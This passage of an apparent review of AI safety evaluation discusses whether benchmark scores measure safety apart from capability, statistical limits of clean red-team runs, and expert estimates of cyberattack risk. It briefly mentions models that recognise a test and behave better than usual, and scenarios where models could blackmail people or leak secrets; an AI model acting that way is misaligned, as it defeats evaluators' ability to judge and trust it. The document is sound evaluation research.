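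O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the product or setting, and that blanket rules don't help anyone choose between these. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for some of this by limiting their claim mainly to misuse and making exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also accept that studying models makes sense when the concern is people relying on wrong medical or legal advice.

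The inability argument is another reply to the objection from context. Context matters only if the model could do the damage in at least one realistic context. GPT-2 couldn't have helped anyone design a weapon in any realistic context, so in that respect its safety was a property of the model. As models improve, they can do more kinds of harm in at least some realistic contexts, so the objection becomes harder to answer.

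Narayanan and Kapoor still support testing what models can do. They assume that people can misuse any model, and they want red teams to find out what attackers could achieve with the best ones, so that defenders have time to prepare. They would give this work to outsiders because developers have a reason not to test too thoroughly. A developer that built the best possible hacking tool from its own model might have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model people could use for attacks.

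### Showing that an ability is absent

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, dispute the inability argument's step from a failed test to a missing ability. Their main example of a test underestimating a model comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. Project Naptime, a Google security project, then connected the same model to better supporting software. The model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt, about 14 times the original rate, and all of them when it had several attempts.

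Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess the risk of misuse, because they need to find only what human attackers could find. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They lose much of this advantage if the company publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, and they may never match a hostile government. The risk from an autonomous model is harder to assess because the model might use abilities that no human tester has brought out.

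A similar doubt applies to tests meant to give early warning. Developers look for precursors, easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursor appears early enough for developers to act before the dangerous ability follows. If a single change in training produces both, the test gives no advance warning.

Bowen and colleagues reply that developers can treat a result as a lower bound and leave a conservative safety margin above it. Clymer and colleagues explain how to measure such a margin by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and on the separate skills it requires. For example, if a model can't exploit a flaw even after testers have pointed it out, it is probably a long way from running a cyberattack on its own.

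Barnett and Thiergart anticipated this reply. They agree that protections must go beyond what a test has demonstrated, but they say nobody can be certain how far. On CyberSecEval 2, a developer that tripled the first score of 5% as a safety margin would have prepared for 15%. This is a strong objection to setting the margin as a fixed multiple of a score. It is weaker against a margin based on task difficulty, because a model that fails tasks much easier than the dangerous ones must improve more before it can do those. But this margin shrinks as models improve, so developers have the least room for error with the most concerning models.

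In practice the two sides hold similar positions. Barnett and Thiergart recommend setting conservative "red lines" and halting development if a model crosses one, at least until the developer can make a principled case for safety. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), they proposed that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that development stop if the developers can't. The remaining disagreement is about whether a company may rely on a wide margin when it releases a model. Bowen and colleagues think this is reasonable, while Barnett and Thiergart don't want test results to be the main basis for such decisions.

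### Present harms and severe future ones

Some critics object mainly to the priorities behind the tests. After the Bletchley Park summit, AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an opinion piece which said that AI policy had taken a "wrong turn" and increasingly looked like "safety washing". It called the assumptions behind the focus on the most advanced models faulty and dangerous.

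Burden argues more specifically that calling some abilities dangerous draws researchers towards them and away from others. Researchers may then overlook the danger to patients from a medical system that performs poorly or treats some groups worse than others. The argument assumes that money, staff and political attention are limited, and that work on severe future harms diverts some of them from helping people whom AI systems are already hurting.

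Shevlane and colleagues observed in 2023 that researchers had tests for bias, toxic language and truthfulness but very few for extreme harms. They proposed adding tests for extreme harms to the existing ones. They left out accidents caused by incompetent models because existing tests already suited that problem. As evidence that severe risks deserve attention, they cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

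Reasonable people can reach very different estimates of expected harm, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If a disaster would kill 50,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year, which is comparable to many present harms. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death every 20 years. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the probability, and surveys of opinion are no substitute for measurement.

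Both sides could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether one kind of work displaces the other. The history of bias testing doesn't settle that question, because researchers kept publishing new tests while developers reported fewer results. To detect displacement, researchers would need to know how companies divide their staff and money between the two.

People's views on which risks matter most also don't determine their views on tests. Barnett and Thiergart worry about catastrophes but are among the tests' sharpest critics. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about much of the alarm over misuse, yet they want more ambitious tests of what attackers could do.

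### What logic settles and what needs evidence

A model can't cause a harm that requires an ability it lacks. But having the ability doesn't mean the model will cause the harm. Failing a test doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability either, unless the testers can show that they would have brought it out if it were there. A benchmark score alone is therefore not enough to justify or condemn a release.

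Actual tests may meet these conditions for some harms and not others, so researchers need evidence for each harm. If novices with a low-scoring model make real progress towards a dangerous goal, the test measured an ability they didn't need. If novices with a high-scoring model do no better than people with a search engine, the high score was a false alarm, at least for novices. Researchers can estimate how much of a model's ability testers tend to miss by retesting old models with new tools, as Project Naptime did. Only records of what happens after release can show how often people use a model's abilities to do harm.

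Researchers first need to know whether a model's score on a hazardous subject adds information beyond its scores on ordinary subjects. If models that do well on ordinary exams always do well on tests of weapons knowledge too, a developer would learn little from a weapons test that it couldn't learn from a chemistry exam.

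## Whether safety scores measure anything apart from general capability

Researchers can check whether a safety benchmark adds anything to general capability benchmarks by running both on the same models and comparing the results. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing* for many of the safety benchmarks then in common use. They worried that a developer could raise its safety scores just by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

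### How the comparison works

The method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and the same spread, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores vary more.
3. Find the table's first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. Each model's value on this sum is its capability score.
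4. Rank the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' capability results, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

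The table below applies the method to four invented models, with two capability benchmarks and three safety tests.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Fairness | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | -1.70 | 55 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 60 | -0.32 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 50 | -0.06 | 75 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 2.08 | 85 | 70 | 50 |

Model A is 1.34 standard deviations below average in maths and 1.07 below in reading. Because there are only two columns and they rise together, the component weights them equally, so A's capability score is -(1.34 + 1.07)/√2, or -1.70. B is better than C at reading but worse at maths, and C's capability score is slightly higher.

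For four models, Spearman's correlation is 1 - S/10, where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The models rank in the same order on the ethics quiz as on capability, so S is 0 and the correlation is 1. On resistance to flattery, A and D swap places, each moving three ranks, so S is 9 + 9 = 18 and the correlation is -0.8. For fairness, S is 10 and the correlation is 0.

### Results on the models of 2024

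The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was about 0.68 in this set of chat models. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 0.82 |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text adventure games) | -0.50 |
| Flattery | Sycophancy | -0.67 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
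| Bias | BBQ, answer given in the text | 0.77 |
| Bias | BBQ, answer missing from the text | -0.37 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval (decisions such as loans) | 0.33 |
| Jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack, using HarmBench requests | -0.28 to -0.43 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, with the score reversed | -0.81 to -0.88 |

"Safetywashing" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated highly with general capability. A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to whether it did. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which only requires them to recognise what people consider wrong. They behaved somewhat worse in the MACHIAVELLI games, where models can seek power and hurt others. More capable models were also more likely to repeat an opinion their user had expressed.

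BBQ shows the same split within one benchmark. Besides questions that leave out the information needed to answer them, it has versions that include it and so test only reading comprehension. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on these versions as a safety measure for its Gemma models, even though BBQ's designers had included them only for comparison.

The correlation with general capability also depends on the scoring rule. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation was 0.33 if a judge checked only for truth, but 0.73 if answers also had to be informative. A model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment", which takes little ability.

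Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Its correlation with capability also depends on how calibration is measured. For this test, Ren and colleagues used MMLU accuracy instead of the capability score. The correlation was 0.96 for one common measure, the Brier score, and 0.20 for another, root mean square calibration error. The Brier score penalizes inaccuracy as well as misplaced confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95%. But the first gets a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the second 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated.

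The WMDP correlations are negative only because Ren and colleagues reversed the score, so that knowing less about weapons counts as safer. Before the reversal, accuracy on the biology questions had a correlation of 0.88 with capability, higher than the 0.83 for MMLU, one of the 12 components of the capability score. A developer in 2024 could therefore have predicted a model's rank on WMDP fairly well from ordinary capability benchmarks. WMDP is more informative when a developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, because success would put the model's accuracy well below what its capability predicts.

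### What the correlations mean

A high correlation between a safety test and capability benchmarks means that they rank models in much the same order. The test may be measuring capability instead of safety, or greater capability may make models safer in the respect being tested. The correlation alone can't show which is true. Ren and colleagues argue that in either case the score will rise as models grow, so safety researchers would do better to work on problems that growth won't solve.

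A near-zero correlation between safety scores and general capability means that something other than capability explains the differences between models' safety scores, but that could be noise. A test that awarded marks by coin toss would produce the same result. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation doesn't show a benchmark is good.

A negative correlation means that more capable models get worse safety scores. This is a clear warning when the score measures flattery, but it is harder to interpret for jailbreaks, because a weak model may resist an attack only by failing to understand it.

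These figures don't show whether either score predicts harm, because the table doesn't include harm. Suppose someone later counts harmful incidents per million conversations with the four invented models. The ethics quiz's correlation with capability is 1 whatever the counts are. But the quiz would have ranked the models correctly by safety if the counts for A to D were 4, 3, 2 and 1, and in exactly the reverse order if they were 1, 2, 3 and 4.

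A safety score that measures only capability can still be useful if capability predicts the harm in question. Capability plausibly predicts how often a model makes factual mistakes in medical advice, but it is much less likely to predict how often the model flatters users.

The correlations also depend on which models were tested. All 26 had published weights, or parameters, numbering from 0.5 billion to 180 billion, and eight came from one family, Qwen 1.5. Correlations tend to be higher across such a wide range than among models of similar ability, so the results are a weak guide to choosing between two leading products.

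### Tests on newer models

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used different tests and a simpler capability score than the earlier study, so theirs is a related study, not a replication.

One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, gives a model 571 records of what agents did and has it label each one safe or unsafe. Models' accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores, but their accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. Whether R-Judge appears to measure general capability can therefore depend on how researchers score the answers.

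R-Judge's official score has a worse problem, because it can rank a model below a program that labels every record unsafe. The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. The program identifies every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its labels are correct, so its F1 is 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

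Wang and colleagues also found that correlations changed a great deal as they added models. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 across their first nine models. In another test, where models could blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, the correlation between capability and good behaviour went from -0.44 across 21 models to -0.16 across 40. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 across 21 models to 0.34 across 41. Ren and colleagues had found negative values for jailbreak resistance, but with different attacks. The uncertainty range for each change includes zero, so it isn't clear that the relationship itself has changed.

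The best evidence that a safety score can measure something besides capability comes from comparing two safety tests. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Wang and colleagues checked whether models that did better on AgentHarm than their capability predicted also did better on a separate jailbreak test. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, an imprecise estimate with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. It suggests that models differ in their tendency to go along with harmful requests, and that examination scores don't measure this difference. Both tests measure much the same behaviour, so the result isn't evidence of safety in general.

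*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how prone agents are to harmful behaviour, also found little connection with capability. Its safety score had a correlation of about 0.10 with models' ratings on LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the worst safety results, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much safer than most models with higher ratings. The ratings measure capability imperfectly, since they reflect which answers people prefer. Their correlation with the capability score in the 2024 study was 0.62.

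### Why safety scores need a capability score beside them

Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety benchmarks whose scores don't rise with capability. But a safety score can mislead researchers who don't know how capable the model is. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and nearly the worst GPQA score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model's AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence. The model also labelled 96% of the safe records in R-Judge as unsafe.

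A model can also be scored as unsafe because it answers incompetently. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models, meaning they trained existing models further for particular tasks. They used five datasets and then gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests. Models that had trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began to give similarly short answers to these requests, such as a single letter, which made no sense as a reply. Llama Guard, the model that judged the replies, marked many of these as unsafe. For one Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the share of replies marked harmful rose from 27% before fine-tuning to 49% in the version that did best on the multiple-choice science questions.

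The opposite mistake is to credit a safety method without checking whether it made the model less capable. When the researchers applied a technique for preserving safety to the smallest Llama model, the share of harmful replies fell from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy on the science questions it had been trained to answer also fell, from 55% to 46%. The choice of safety test could also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, a larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another.

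Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that researchers should fine-tune towards a specific capability goal and report how coherent the replies are alongside any safety result. They studied only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and leading models are unlikely to answer a dangerous request with a stray letter. Their advice is still compatible with the 2024 study's call for benchmark designers to publish correlations with capability, because both would give readers the capability results they need to interpret a safety score.

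### One trait or several

If safety scores measure something besides capability, they may measure several things. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They warn that poor construct validity can mislead research and policy, and they published a checklist for benchmark designers. One statistical check of construct validity is whether a single number per model is enough to predict that model's answers, as it should be if the test measures a single trait.

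Researchers can check this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. An ordinary score counts every item equally, whereas item response theory estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker candidates. In a test of harmful requests, a model usually passes an item by refusing, so a difficult item is one that only the strictest models refuse.

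In the common version of item response theory, the probability that a model passes an item is 1/(1 + e^(-a(θ - b))), where θ is the model's level on the trait, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates models. If a is 2, a model at level 1 has an 88% chance of passing an item of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of passing one of difficulty 2. If the items measure two traits, each model needs two levels. For example, a model might refuse most harmful requests about weapons but few requests that infringe copyright.

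*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to eight safety benchmarks, then looked for common factors behind the results of 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variation, and three explained 77%. In the 2024 capability results, a single component explained 71% of the variation, though that analysis used a different method and different models.

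The three factors are refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful, so a developer can raise a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

The third factor is less convincing. It links AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions. Of the eight benchmarks, only these two are scored by searching replies for set phrases, which may partly explain why they correlate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their names for the factors are summaries, not proven traits. They didn't compare the factors with general capability, but the 2024 results for TruthfulQA suggest that the truthfulness factor may substantially reflect it.

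A single benchmark can also measure a mix of traits, as *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found for HarmBench. The researchers used results from Stanford University's HELM Safety leaderboard for 81 language models and 398 items. They hid a fifth of the pass and fail results, fitted statistical models to the rest, and used log-loss to measure how well each predicted the hidden results. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily and is lower for better predictions.

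The best statistical model with one trait had a log-loss of 0.322. A model with three traits, one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, lowered this to 0.258. This is roughly equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true result from 72% to 77%. The improvement is modest, though it appeared in all five random splits of the data.

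Much of the improvement from adding a second trait comes from HarmBench's copyright items. Reproducing a song lyric depends largely on what a model memorised in training, whereas refusing to help with a poison depends on its training to refuse. Without the copyright items, adding a second trait reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. A single HarmBench score is therefore a poor summary of the full set of items, but a more reasonable one of the direct and scenario-based requests combined.

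Some of the apparent differences between companies may come from combining different behaviours in one score. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal, their pass rates still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately for each of the three kinds of request, only one item differed, although separate matching could also hide real differences. The results depend on two language models as judges, and the researchers didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring.

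### Tests that nearly every model passes

The researchers could analyse only HarmBench because nearly every model passed nearly every item in the other three HELM Safety datasets that test refusal. Average pass rates on those three were between 0.92 and 0.94, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench.

Saturation may mean that developers have solved the problem the test covers. A saturated test can still reveal an unusually weak model or a new version that is worse than the last. But including a saturated test in an overall score can make that score misleadingly high. If the four datasets counted equally, a model with average results would score about 0.87 overall while failing a third of the HarmBench items.

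Saturation also makes correlations less informative, because the models' ranking then depends on only a few items. When Wang and colleagues ran their jailbreak test with a single well-known attack, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the test's adjusted correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50. When they averaged over three attacks, no model had a perfect score and the correlation rose to 0.72. A weak relationship between a safety test and anything else, including harm, may therefore only mean that the test is too easy. A perfect score on an easy test also doesn't rule out failures too rare for a few hundred items to reveal.

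## What a clean score shows about rare harms

Suppose a developer sends a model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and the model refuses them all. The measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a small trial has a side effect. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) describes a simple way to handle it.

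### The rule of three

Under the rule of three, if none of n independent trials ends in failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If a model fails on each request with probability p, it handles n independent requests safely with probability (1 - p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which n requests without a failure would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 - p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05). For small p, the left side is about -np and the right side is very close to -3, so p is about 3/n.

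For 520 requests, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That may be low enough for a minor harm on a small service. But if a large service receives a million such requests a year, the clean run is compatible with about 5,700 harmful replies. An attacker can also rephrase a request and try again. At a failure rate of 0.57%, 400 independent attempts have about a 90% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer would need a clean run of three million requests.

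The bound means that a model with a true failure rate above 0.57% would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. The probability that the true rate is below 0.57% also depends on what we knew about the model before the test, so it need not be 95%.

### How much a clean run should change our minds

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean run should change our beliefs. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, but the argument is elementary probability that anyone can check.

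The calculation compares two possibilities. Either the model is unsafe and fails at a rate p_u, or it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is its probability if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable:

[(1 - p_u)/(1 - p_s)]^n

We multiply our earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. The table shows two cases with 520 requests, both starting from a 50% chance that the model is unsafe.

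| Failure rates compared | Chance of a clean run if unsafe | Chance of a clean run if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is unsafe after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.073 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |

A clean run is strong evidence at the higher pair of rates but weak evidence at the lower pair, 0.1% and 0.05%, because both models would probably pass. The small gap between those two rates is only part of the reason. Even if the alternative were a model that never failed, the ratio would be 0.59, and the chance that the tested model is unsafe would fall only to 37%.

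A single failure can be reassuring when failures are common. Over 520 requests, a model that fails 1% of the time produces about five failures on average, and one that fails 0.5% of the time produces between two and three. If testers see only one, the likelihood ratio is about 0.15, which favours the lower failure rate. At the lower pair of rates, one failure gives a ratio of 1.54, which favours the higher rate. Kaur uses results like these to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

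The argument is sound, but when a clean run would be strong evidence, even the acceptable model would rarely produce one. In the table, its chance is only 7.4%. Most of the time testers will see a few failures and have to decide whether the number is low enough, and 520 requests are too few for that. Kaur estimates that a test of this size would detect the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% only 23% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, testers would need about 3,700 requests for each model.

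### How many requests a developer needs

The worse an unsafe release would be compared with an unnecessary delay, the smaller the likelihood ratio has to be. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad, it should allow the release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. If the odds were even before the test, that requires a ratio of 0.01 or lower. The next table gives Kaur's figures for the number of requests a model must handle without failure, assuming an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

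| Effect on the odds that the model is unsafe | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% | Unsafe rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divided by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divided by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If a harm is ten times rarer, the developer needs about ten times as many requests. The largest of the eight public test sets in the analysis has 2,100 items, which is enough for every row at a rate of 1%, only the top row at 0.1%, and no rows at the lower rates.

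Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 requests. With that limit, a clean run can't halve the odds once the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%. Developers with automated grading could probably send more requests, but writing 100,000 that are really different from one another would be much harder.

Nobody knows whether help with biological weapons, for example, is rare enough to fall below this line. Kaur assumed the failure rates in the analysis rather than measuring them, and makes no claim about any particular hazard. Kaur concludes that if a harm is that rare, developers should look for other evidence instead of trying to rule it out with a larger benchmark.

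### Independent trials and representative requests

The rule of three and the likelihood ratio both assume independent trials. Benchmark designers often write many requests from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If 520 requests come in groups of 25, and results within a group have a correlation of only 0.1, they carry about as much information as 153 independent requests. As a rough guide, that raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 2%.

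A similar problem arises when testers ask for several replies to each request. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 test requests led to a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that the testers sampled five replies per request, or 1,640 in total. The card doesn't give the number of those replies that were harmful. That number matters most to users, because they receive individual replies. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

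The calculations also assume that the test requests are representative of those the model will receive in use. Suppose a model always complies with harmful requests in one language other than English, and 1% of the harmful requests it receives are in that language. If the test is entirely in English, the model can pass any number of items and still comply with 1% of harmful requests in use. No statistical formula can correct for this, because the test contains no information about the missing language.

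Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of similarity in wording and meaning, the benchmark items were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, since harmful requests ought to differ from everyday conversation. It would be better to compare them with requests from real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

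The rate also depends on who or what grades the replies. If the grader misses half of the harmful ones, the upper bound on the true rate roughly doubles.

### Getting more evidence from each attempt

Developers can sometimes learn more from a few skilled attempts than from thousands of fixed requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it tries to break a model and fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 requests to provide the same evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%.

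Even if the team has a high success rate, its failure to break a new model may be weak evidence that the model is acceptable. If the team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, it fails against 10% and 15% of them respectively, a ratio of only 0.67. Developers therefore need to know the team's success rate against each kind of model. They can estimate the rate for unsafe models by testing the team on a model they know is unsafe. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate because they would first have to establish that some model is acceptable.

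Independent attempts are also easy to overcount. A tester who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made one attempt. A second independent attempt means starting again with a different person or method. If the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual, the team's failure to elicit harm is weaker evidence of safety than its record against the known unsafe model would suggest.

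### Weighting failures by how often people ask

We can infer little about the amount of harm from even an accurate failure rate unless we know how often people make the kind of request being tested and how serious each failure is. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on the proportion of items a model passes or fails. Only 36 grade the severity of failures, and only 14 of those include a justification for the grades.

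Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate by the share of real requests that fall into the same category:

expected frequency = (1 - refusal rate) × share of real requests

The refusal rates come from the 2024 version of AIR-BENCH, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with a chatbot. The table below shows the formula's results for two older models, Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

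| Category | Share of real requests | Opus refuses | Llama refuses | Opus answers, per 100,000 requests of all kinds | Llama answers, per 100,000 requests of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 90.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 91.0% | 82.2% | 13 | 25 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 1,850 | 1,174 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 79.3% | 136 | 164 |

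If the four categories count equally, Opus looks slightly safer than Llama, with an average refusal rate of 85% against 83%. With the weighting, Llama looks safer, because it answers about 1,370 of these requests in every 100,000 and Opus answers about 2,000. Yu and colleagues say their method preserves the ranking of models, but this holds only within a category.

One version of the paper has a short table that probably swaps the labels for violence and sexual content. It gives an expected frequency of 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content, but applying the formula to that table's own refusal rates gives about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content. The paper's full table of 20 models agrees with the formula, listing 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content in the row for Claude 3 Haiku.

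The weighting brings a benchmark closer to real use, but it assumes that models refuse real requests as often as they refuse benchmark items in the same category. The weights also depend on whose conversations are in the sample, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat may not be typical.

A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out severity. Sexual content makes up more than 85% of the weighted total for both models, while self-harm is close to zero. An erotic story written for an adult may hurt nobody, while a single reply that encourages a suicidal person to act could contribute to a death. The formula also leaves out what users do after they get a reply.

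Yu and colleagues also account for severity in a small demonstration benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. They combine the quality of the models' replies with estimates of how many teenagers use each product and how common and severe each problem is. Experts helped convert four levels of severity into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. For scenarios involving suicide attempts, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5.

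Yu and colleagues estimated a total burden 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol because they assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of these users and Claude 3%. Both models fell below the benchmark's standard in 12.5% of cases, and the figures imply a somewhat lower burden per conversation for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate of total burden is useful to a public health agency deciding which product to examine first, but much less useful to a parent deciding which one is safer.

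Yu and colleagues state that their figure doesn't estimate how many teenagers came to harm. A language model graded the replies, and it agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of 30.

### Asking experts what a score means

For some severe harms, developers have neither a large enough test nor a record of past cases. Researchers led by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, have tried asking experts to translate benchmark scores into probabilities. Their pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), describes a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large company, gets into its systems, installs malware and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated the probability of only one step, that the group would successfully create and deploy the malware,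 assuming that the phishing had worked and that the group could use all of the model's abilities.

The scores came from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. The benchmark records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the criminals were to succeed if this was the hardest puzzle their model could solve. They told the experts to assume that criminals without a model had a 25% chance of success, a figure professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

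The experts worked in two groups and spent 15 minutes on each puzzle. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it with their group and then revised it. The table shows the range of revised estimates for the four easier puzzles.

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
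| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

In the pilot, the criminals' estimated overall chance of success was 30% to 35% with the models available at the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve Cybench's hardest puzzles.

The two groups had the same information about the puzzles but disagreed about what it meant for a real attack, so more accurate Cybench scores wouldn't settle their disagreement. Group A thought that because many criminal groups have limited technical skills, a model that could solve difficult puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the puzzles were isolated problems, whereas making working malware involves dealing with many connected ones. They added that few criminals know how to use a model effectively.

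The agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts saw one another's estimates before revising their own. On the 244-minute puzzle, one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% after a discussion with two colleagues who had written 55% and 60%. The sample was also very small. The researchers invited 20 experts, but some declined, withdrew or left early, and two had misunderstood the question, which left only five estimates for that puzzle.

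The format may also have pushed the estimates up. The experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that they felt inclined to give a higher number each time. Others made different assumptions about details the question didn't specify, such as how well the company defended itself and whether the model could solve the puzzle reliably or only once.

In their later study of nine kinds of cyberattack, Murray and colleagues asked experts for more detail. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part in estimating the risk of ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor in the risk, such as the number of attackers or the chance of getting into a network, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts made these estimates for several levels of benchmark performance and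 revised them after a discussion.

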